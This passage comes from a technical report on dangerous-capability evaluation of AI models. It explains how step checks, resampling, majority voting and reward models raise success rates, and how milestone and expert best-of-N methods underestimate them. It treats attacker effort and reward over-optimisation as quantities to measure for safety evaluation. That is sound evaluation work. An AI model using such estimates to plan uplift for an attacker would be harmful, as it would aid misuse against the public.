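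The saving depends on being able to continue from the last good step. If every failure sends the person back to the beginning, they need five successes in a row, which takes 62 step-attempts on average even though they notice each failure at once. The differences grow quickly with the length of the task:

| Feedback | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| After each step, continuing from the last good one | 10 | 20 |
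| After each step, starting over after a failure | 62 | 2,046 |
| Only at the end | 160 | 10,240 |

Even one extra check can help a lot. If the person can confirm the result after the third of five steps and continue from there, they need 8 tries at the first three steps and 4 tries at the last two. That is 32 step-attempts, a fifth of what they would need with a check only at the end.

A reliable check on the finished result doesn't always provide a check on the steps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with logic circuits that have on-off inputs. Testing a complete setting of the inputs is quick, but deciding whether a partial setting can still lead to a solution is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Sudoku players run into a similar problem when a wrong digit causes no visible conflict until much later.

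A check on the steps need not be very accurate to be useful. Suppose it never rejects a good step and catches 40% of bad ones. If a person has to choose between a good step and a bad one, and tosses a coin whenever the check rejects neither, they pick the good step 70% of the time. Mistakes accumulate over a long task, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that the overall chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of failing at each step, even when the steps affect one another. If the person fails at each of five steps at most 2% of the time, they fail at the whole task at most 10% of the time.

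### Counting a selector's help in bits

Information theory lets us measure a selector's contribution in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such answers can single out one item among eight, since 2^3 = 8, and in general it takes log2(n) bits to single out one of n. A selector that picks one of n attempts therefore supplies at most log2(n) bits, which is 4 bits for 16 attempts and about 6.6 bits for 100.

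Each bit of selection can at most double the success rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts include a success is at most n times p, and no selector can exceed that chance. If p is 0.1%, even a perfect selector choosing among 16 attempts succeeds at most 1.6% of the time.

A person who can recognise good steps may contribute far more than someone who sees only finished results, because the information from each choice adds up. Picking from 16 options at each of ten steps supplies up to 40 bits, as much as picking one complete run from about a trillion.

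### Estimating success rates that are too low to measure

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these ideas in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to estimate how often an agent would complete a task it had failed in every test run. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the DeepMind methods and tests how well they work.

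The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage as though it had completed the earlier ones, measures its success rate on that stage, and multiplies the rates together. The starting point can come from a human-written solution or one of the model's own successful runs.

For example, if the agent passes each of two milestones one time in twenty, it completes the task one time in 400. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them would fail at the first milestone and provide almost no information about the second. Testing each milestone a hundred times takes about as much computation. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, an earlier post on the same research from MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers),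 simulated this case and found that the milestone estimate had 9.5 times less variance than the estimate from full runs.

When the agent cannot pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N continuations and sorts them by the probability the model gives them, most likely first. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one they believe will make progress. If it is number i on the list, the expert's help counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits.

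This formula assumes that the expert picks continuation i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Suppose the expert picks the first, then the third, then the first again. These choices take 1, 3.6 and 1 bits, or 5.6 in total. Multiplying the probabilities, 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 48, or about 2%.

### Why these estimates are usually too low

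Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N counts at least one bit for every step, however easy the step is. If an agent has fixed a bug and must then print "hello world", the extra step halves the estimated chance of success but hardly changes the actual chance. An evaluator could add enough trivial steps to give an easy task the same number of bits as a hard one, so no formula can convert bits into success rates.

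Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so they could measure the true success rates. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task with 16 continuations at each step. Five of the ten tasks are below, with success judged by the final answer alone.

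| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Edit a script, run it, then edit it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The doubling task shows the one-bit problem. It has eight very easy steps, and the first choice at each step counts as one bit, so the estimate is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. The expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks, even though Højmark and colleagues left out failed expert-guided runs, and including those would have lowered the estimates further.

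The milestone method's estimates were much more accurate under strict grading, which required the agent to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order. With this grading, the measured rate fell within the method's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low each time.

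The reason is that agents can reach the right answer without following the planned route. They may complete the stages in another order, skip one, or guess an intermediate result. In one test problem, the model was expected to work in kilometres per hour but used marathons per hour instead. The MATS post suggests using the method only for tasks with one plausible route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which requires downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address in that order.

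The solution a stage starts from can make the estimate too low or too high. On the script-editing task, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions hurt performance in the next stage. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%.

In a safety evaluation, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. An evaluator who relied on expert best-of-N would have put GPT-4o's success rate on the freon calculation at 0.2%, when the model got it right 91% of the time. A successful expert-guided run still shows that someone who recognises good steps as well as that expert could complete the task with the model, but it gives little evidence of what a novice could do.

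Milestone success rates also help estimate how much work a particular attacker would need. In the example with two milestones, each with a success rate of one in twenty, an attacker who can check each milestone and continue from it needs an average of 40 milestone attempts, while one who can check only the final result needs an average of 400 full runs.

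## Resampling until an imperfect check passes

Those averages hold only if the attacker's check never makes a mistake. Most checks sometimes accept a wrong attempt, so a person who resamples until something passes may stop at a false positive. Further sampling doesn't solve the problem, because the next attempt to pass is just as likely to be wrong.

### The ceiling that false positives impose

Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct. Let t be the probability that the check accepts a correct attempt (its true-positive rate) and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one (its false-positive rate). Of all attempts, a share pt are correct and pass, and a share (1 - p)f are wrong and pass. An accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability

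precision = pt / (pt + (1 - p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so precision is a ceiling on what resampling can achieve at a given task.

Suppose a check accepts every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an accepted attempt is correct 72% of the time. On a harder task where the model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, a thousand attempts contain 5 correct ones and 995 wrong ones. All 5 correct attempts pass, but so do about 20 wrong ones, so an accepted attempt is correct only 20% of the time. The check is much less useful on the harder task, where the person needs it most. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for a check that never rejects correct work, and shows that the risk of a false positive always rises as the model gets weaker.

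With a limited number of attempts, the person may also end up with nothing that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the chance of ending with a correct attempt after n tries as

precision × (1 - (1 - s)^n)

where s is the share of all attempts that pass, pt + (1 - p)f. For the harder task in the example, this gives:

| Attempts | Oracle | With the check | Verifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 points |
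| 10 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 39.4% | 18.5% | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 20.1% | 79 points |

With ten attempts, the check is almost as good as an oracle because a false positive is unlikely in so few tries. With a thousand, the oracle score is close to 100%, but a person relying on the check still ends up with a wrong answer four times out of five. An evaluator who tested the check only on small batches would see almost no verifier gap.

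If a check never accepts wrong attempts, rejecting some correct ones only means that the person needs more tries. If it sometimes accepts wrong attempts, both error rates matter. When the check accepts a fraction t of correct attempts and a fraction f of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f, which is 50 in the example. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, t/f must exceed 999 for an accepted attempt to be more likely right than wrong.

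### Weak models and weak tests

Brown and colleagues had found that, on tasks with automatic tests, weaker models given many attempts could outperform stronger models given one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether this would still hold if the tests were incomplete, and gave the first full account of how incomplete tests limit the accuracy that resampling can reach.

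They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They checked solutions with the tests that came with each set, and used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the standard for correctness. They generated at least 200 attempts per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then counted how many of the solutions that passed the original tests also passed the larger suites.

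The weaker the model, the more often its accepted solutions failed the extended tests, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. A person using one of these models with the original tests therefore could not match that rate, even with unlimited attempts.

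In one false positive, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A solution from the small model CodeGen-6B also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues found that problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted solutions were correct. False positives also followed instructions about naming and comments less often than correct solutions did, which might give a careful reader a weak clue.

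These results come from short problems and human-written tests. The extended tests may also miss errors, in which case the true ceilings are lower. The ceilings apply only to resampling, so a person who repairs a failed solution or writes a better test could exceed them.

Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false-positive rate" for the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which falls as models improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports f, the share of wrong attempts that pass, and finds that it rises with model strength. On HumanEval, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so the tests miss a larger share of them.

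Both trends can hold at once because a strong model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With the values of f above, and a check that accepts all correct work, precision is 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. If f had stayed at 1.5%, the strong model's precision would have been 99.7%. An evaluator therefore has to measure f again for each new model, even if the tests have not changed.

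### When more attempts make things worse

If a false positive has no penalty, extra attempts never reduce the chance of success. They can do harm when acting on a wrong answer has bad consequences, such as a bug in released software. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct solution a score of 1, a false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and a score of 0 if nothing passed. They then shuffled the order of 200 attempts per HumanEval problem 1,000 times and calculated the average score for each limit on the number of attempts.

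The best limit on attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. This happens because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. The model usually solves an easy problem within a few attempts, so a problem with no accepted attempt after several tries is probably hard. On hard problems, a larger share of accepted attempts are wrong.

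Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this process. Based on their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. It assumes the tests accept all correct solutions and a quarter of wrong ones. Each row below assumes that every earlier attempt failed the tests.

| Attempt | Chance the problem is easy | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong |
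|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 15.2% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the person should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to hurt than help. If the harm is twice the benefit, they should make only one attempt. If it is ten times the benefit, they should not use the model at all, because even the first attempt has a negative expected value.

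Acting on an accepted attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds R/(1 + R), where R is the loss from a false positive divided by the gain from a success. For R = 4, that is 80%. The best number of attempts varies between models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why it was much higher for some, such as the Code Llama family, when R was low. An evaluator can't apply these limits to an attacker without knowing the loss from a failed attack, which depends on the target and its defences.

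### Stricter thresholds and the ROC curve

Some checks give a score, and the person sets the threshold an attempt must reach to pass. Raising this threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a given task, the curve and the model's success rate together determine how accurate resampling will be.

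The hypothetical check below has three thresholds. The model succeeds on a fraction p = 1% of attempts. If the check passes a fraction t of correct attempts and a fraction f of incorrect ones, getting a pass takes 1/(pt + (1 - p)f) attempts on average.

| Threshold | t | f | Precision | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 9 |
| Medium | 30% | 1% | 23.3% | 78 |
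| Strict | 5% | 0.1% | 33.6% | 671 |

A stricter threshold gives better precision here but takes many more attempts. Precision keeps rising only while t falls by a smaller proportion than f. If both halve each time the person tightens the threshold beyond "strict", t/f stays at 50 and precision stays at 33.6%, so the extra attempts don't help. The ceiling on precision therefore depends on the slope of the ROC curve near the origin, where almost nothing passes. It reaches 100% only if some correct attempts score higher than any wrong one.

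The person can also draw a fixed number of attempts and take the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues show that, for well-behaved ROC curves, this is no more accurate than resampling until a score passes a threshold, given the same average number of attempts. As the number of attempts grows, both methods approach the same accuracy ceiling.

People planning a safety evaluation can learn little about the accuracy ceiling from the first few attempts, because accuracy with a few attempts depends on one end of the ROC curve and accuracy with many attempts depends on the other. Dorner and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when a small model wrote the answers and two larger models scored them. The two scorers gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but one was clearly better with more.

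To find the ceiling, an evaluator needs to study the highest-scoring wrong attempts, which are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of wrong attempts pass the check (f < 0.1%) takes a sample of about 3,000 wrong attempts, none of which pass.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates the error rates from a small labelled pilot instead of extending a curve. With a simulated check, its forecasts from 32 attempts per problem up to 8,192 were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law. With real software tests, the advantage was only about half a percentage point.

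The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the person can make. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined a software agent's repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, after a language model had scored each repair from 0 to 1. With one attempt per problem, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected repairs were correct and there were no others to replace them. The paper's planning method used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

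### Repeating and combining checks

An obvious way to raise the ceiling is to check each attempt more than once. In the earlier task, 0.5% of attempts succeed and the check accepts 2% of wrong ones. If a second check has the same error rate and errs independently of the first, only 0.04% of wrong attempts pass both, and precision rises from 20% to 93%.

But if half the wrong attempts that pass one check also pass the other, 1% pass both and precision rises only to 33%. How much a second check helps therefore depends mainly on whether the two make the same mistakes.

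Rerunning the same software tests normally gives the same result, but a language model used as a judge can change its verdict from one call to the next, so repeating it might help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this with eight such judges, picking one at random for each call and taking the majority verdict. Using nine calls instead of one raises the ceiling only if it improves t/f.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine calls raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The number of problems solved barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most judges share. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter. With 64 attempts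 per question, it added 4.8 points to the score.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli calculated the effective number of independent votes as

k / (1 + (k - 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take it past 1/r, or about 2.6.

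The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared errors may instead be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A separate test on choosing the better of two answers gave a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes.

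Judges from different companies may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, panels of newer models may provide even less independent information.

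Combining checks that work in different ways might do better, though the evidence is mixed. *Theoria* (2026) compared two judges that read a whole argument with a system that checks each step as a separate change to the previous one. On 13 of the 15 problems where at least one of the three methods made an error, at least one other method was right. A majority vote was more precise than any single method and also accepted more answers. But 15 problems is a small sample, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated grader shared most of their confident errors, so passing work from one to the other gained little.

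Errors can also cluster by task. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that when one check misjudged an attempt at a problem, it tended to misjudge other attempts at that problem too, although differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of this. In the contest-programming data in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. On those few, someone who resamples may see the same plausible mistake pass repeatedly. Averaging f across tasks hides this, so an evaluator should measure f separately for each task where possible.

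An evaluator can measure what a second check adds by running it only on wrong attempts that passed the first check and counting how many it accepts. Multiplying the two checks' separate error rates usually overstates the benefit.

### A cheap filter before a costly test

An imperfect check is most useful when a decisive test follows it. The decisive test catches the false positives, so they waste time and money but no longer limit the final success rate.

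Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts. Producing and filtering an attempt costs $10, and the filter accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. A test that is always right costs $10,000.

Of 1,000 attempts, 10 are correct, and 9 of those pass the filter. Another 99 wrong attempts also pass. The person spends $10,000 on the attempts and $1,080,000 on decisive tests of the 108 that pass, and gets 9 confirmed successes at about $121,000 each. Without the filter, each success would take an average of 100 decisive tests and cost about $1 million.

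More generally, the average cost of one confirmed success is

A / (pt) + C / precision

where A is the cost of an attempt with its filter and C is the cost of the decisive test. In the example, the attempts account for about $1,100 and the tests for $120,000, so almost any improvement in precision is worth paying for. The lenient threshold in the ROC table has the same error rates as this filter. Moving to the medium threshold would cut the average cost to about $46,000, even though it discards 70% of correct attempts. With the strict threshold the cost would rise again, to about $50,000, because the person would need 2,000 attempts for each confirmed success.

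When a decisive check costs almost nothing, the second part of the formula becomes negligible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A computer checked every proof, so nobody had to pay an expert to sort through the failures. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solved problem cost about $10,000 on average.

An earlier project on Erdős problems did need people for the final check. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened answers to 700 conjectures listed as open in a database, and human experts then evaluated them. Thirteen results survived, but according to the survey, 13/700 should not be read as a success rate because some of the thirteen solutions were already in the literature. Even with a good final test, the evaluator has to define success before counting successes.

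Average cost can also be misleading when a person can run only a few decisive tests. With the lenient filter, each test has an 8.3% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 35% with five tests and 65% with twelve. These figures come from the formula for independent attempts, with precision in place of p and the number of tests the person can run in place of n. If the filter keeps passing the same mistake, the tests will tend to fail together and the real chances will be lower, unless the person can learn from a failed test and change the approach.

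The timing of the decisive test matters too. Suppose a task has five steps, and an accepted result at each step is correct 72% of the time. If the person builds on each accepted result and tests only the finished work, all five steps are correct just 19% of the time. *NOVA* (2026) analyses a similar problem in automated research, where an AI system adds accepted results to its store of knowledge and uses them to generate new ones. A false positive can then cause further errors of the same kind, so an early decisive test can save more work than it takes.

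## Choosing by majority vote or by reward model

A person who has no test to run can still choose among a model's attempts by taking a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, or by using a second model, called a reward model, to score the attempts and picking the one with the highest score. Neither method checks an attempt the way a proof checker or a test suite does. A vote works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer, and a reward model works only if what it learned from other problems applies to this one.

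### What a vote converges on

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means grouping the attempts by final answer and choosing the most common answer. That answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

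Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 30% of the time. On question A, it gives each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. On question B, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and many rare wrong answers the remaining 30%.

| Attempts | Oracle, either question | Vote on A | Vote on B | Vote, average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 63% | 35% | 49% |
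| 100 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 11% | 56% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | >99.9% | <0.1% | 50% |

With 20 attempts, the oracle score is already 99.9% on both questions. As attempts increase, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 100% on A and zero on B, where the common mistake becomes more likely to win.

The average in the last column rises and then falls. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found the same pattern in experiments and traced it to the mix of easy and hard questions in a task. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that voting accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of questions whose most common answer is right. They call this share the modal ceiling, although accuracy can exceed it before converging, as it does here at 100 attempts.

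Majority voting converges faster when the margin between the two most common answers is larger. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the chance of any other answer beating the most common one shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts multiplied by the square of the margin. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that 4 divided by the square of the margin is about enough attempts to identify the most common answer with 95% confidence, which is 400 attempts for a margin of ten percentage points and 10,000 for a margin of two.

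### How much voting recovers

Bay and Yearick measured the modal ceiling on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 256 attempts per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, and the oracle score reached 88%. Voting achieved about 30% of the possible gain from the single-attempt score to the oracle score.

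More than half of the model's attempts were correct on only 20% of these problems. In the other problems that the vote got right, as in question A, the right answer won with a minority of the votes because the wrong answers differed from one another.

Stronger models leave a smaller gap, partly because they produce the right answer more often. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote of 16 attempts. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the attempts in only 43% of cases, so no selector could have found it in the other 57%.

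Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single attempt, a majority vote over 64 attempts made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because some questions gained as much as 70 points. Llama-3-8B started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

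In Bahuguna's experiment, trusting the vote only when most attempts agreed did not work. On the questions with the highest agreement, the vote was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did worse on these questions than on those with the lowest agreement. Bahuguna could not explain this. Agreement between different models can be more informative, as it was for Kohli's panel of nine judges.

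Voting across different models is not reliably better than using the best one, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote.

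Ma and Zhang tested several ways of correcting a vote. They obtained eight more answers and changed the result only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Eight more attempts by the same model almost never changed the result. When the model wrote eight programs to calculate the answer, and at least six had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 and made no right ones wrong. Help from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 per 100, but the combination showed no advantage over that model alone.

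Evaluators can assess any selector the same way, by counting how many wrong choices it corrects and how many right ones it spoils, since a small net gain may consist of many changes in both directions. They should also compare the result with a single attempt by the strongest model that the user or attacker can get.

### Code, plans and designs

Majority voting requires that different attempts can produce the same answer. Two working programs for the same task almost always differ in their text, as do two research plans or two engineering designs. Each attempt then gets one vote, and voting is no better than choosing at random.

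To vote on programs, a person can run them all on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. The outputs then serve as short answers to vote on, but the programs in the largest group may share a bug. To vote on plans, the person can take a separate vote on each decision, such as which of four methods to use, but the winning choices may come from different plans and may not work together.

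*The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes two other approaches. The model can read all the attempts and choose the most coherent one, or developers can train a separate model to read them and write a final answer. Both use a model's judgement instead of a vote count, so they can succeed when the right answer is in the minority, but they can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

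An evaluator should therefore not assume that majority-vote scores on a multiple-choice test show what a user could achieve on the open-ended version of the task. Even on questions with short answers, voting may add little. OpenAI saw almost no gain from it in biology (discussed in the section on biological and chemical weapons).

### Scoring whole attempts or single steps

A reward model takes a task and an attempt and returns a score, so it can rank attempts that have no short answer to compare. Developers train it on attempts that people or programs have labelled, often in pairs where a person has marked the better one.

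An outcome reward model learns from one label for the whole attempt, such as whether the final answer was right. A process reward model learns from a label for each step, and its user has to combine the step scores into one score for the attempt. Multiplying them treats each score as the probability that the step is right. If four steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.5, the attempt gets 0.46. Multiplication also penalises long attempts: twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five give 0.90. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but ignores how small doubts add up over many steps.

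In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem and trained a second model, an outcome model, to predict which were right. A 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better when the outcome model selected from its solutions than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared majority voting with an outcome reward model and a process reward model, using up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Majority voting selected a correct answer for 69.6% of the problems, the outcome model for 72.4% and the process model for 78.2%. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps to train the process model. An attacker could download a similar model for mathematics, but would need experts to label steps in a field with no published model.

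A reward model may also reward the wrong qualities. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that such models often learn to favour longer answers. Someone who cannot judge the attempts would probably not notice this.

### Why a good ranking can fail in a large pool

Researchers often measure a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a correct attempt gets a higher score than a wrong one. Even a model with 99% pairwise accuracy may pick a wrong attempt from a thousand, because choosing the best of a thousand is much harder than choosing between two.

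Suppose a pool of 1,000 attempts contains 10 correct ones, and a reward model ranks a typical correct attempt below 1% of the 990 wrong ones. About ten wrong attempts then rank above it. The top-ranked attempt may still be correct, because the highest-ranked of the ten correct attempts will usually rank above a typical one.

Whether it is correct depends on where the reward model makes its errors. Two extreme cases both have 99% pairwise accuracy:

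- One wrong attempt in a hundred is so plausible that it outscores every correct attempt. A pool with 990 wrong attempts almost certainly contains one of these, so the top-ranked attempt is wrong.
- One correct attempt in a hundred scores below every wrong attempt, and all other correct attempts score above every wrong one. The top-ranked attempt is then almost certainly correct.

In a pool of ten attempts with one correct, the reward model in the first case would still choose the correct one 91% of the time. Testing it on small pools or measuring its pairwise accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem.

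*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing by reward model succeeds when a correct attempt scores higher than every wrong one. On one mathematics question, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was correct in 30% of attempts. Choosing by reward model raised that rate, but it stayed below 80% however many attempts they used. On about 175 of the 500 questions they tested, the best-scored of 64 attempts was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, so the result depended substantially on which attempts happened to be in the pool.

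### Over-optimisation

Additional attempts can reduce the chance of ending with a correct one when a reward model makes the choice, though they never do with an accept-or-reject check. A larger pool contains more extreme scores, and the highest may belong to an attempt that the reward model scored far too high. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

In the invented example below, 20% of attempts are correct. One attempt in a thousand is wrong but outscores every correct one, and all other wrong attempts score below the correct ones.

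| Attempts | Oracle | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | <0.1% |

The reward model's pairwise accuracy here is about 99.9%. Its score almost matches the oracle's with ten attempts, but with ten thousand the answer it selects is nearly always wrong.

A standard formula limits how far choosing the highest score can move the distribution of outputs from what the model would normally produce:

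distance ≤ log n - (n - 1)/n

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the formula gives it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To derive the formula, let u be an attempt's rank among all the attempts the model might produce, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. An attempt at rank u wins if the other n - 1 all rank below it, which has probability u^(n-1). Since any of the n attempts could win, choosing the highest score multiplies the probability density at rank u by n × u^(n-1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning attempts gives the formula. If some attempts tie, the distance is smaller.

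The limit is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The distance grows slowly, by at most about 0.7 nats with each doubling of n. But the factor n × u^(n-1) is close to n for the highest scores, so when n is 1,000, the few attempts that a reward model overrates most can become almost a thousand times as likely.

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall beyond about 400 attempts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for true quality, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and used the smaller ones to choose attempts. With more attempts, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the distance above, true quality followed d × (a - b × d), where a and b are constants for each reward model,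 so it peaked at d = a/(2b).

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far the chosen attempt can fall short of an ideal choice. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the expected shortfall is, up to a constant factor, at most

C × log(1/e) / N + e × √N

where N is the number of attempts and e is the reward model's typical error on the model's outputs. C measures how rarely the model produces good attempts. On right-or-wrong tasks it is about 1/p, where p is the chance that one attempt is correct.

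The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good attempt, while the second grows as the pool becomes more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second kind of loss occurs in some cases, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. The best number of attempts depends on C and e, which a user facing a new problem does not know.

Their experiments show how much accuracy depends on the quality of the reward model. They generated 20,000 attempts per question with a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and repeatedly drew pools of 8,192 from them. The table gives the change in accuracy on the GSM8K word problems, relative to a single attempt.

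| Reward model | Parameters | Highest score | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | -5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
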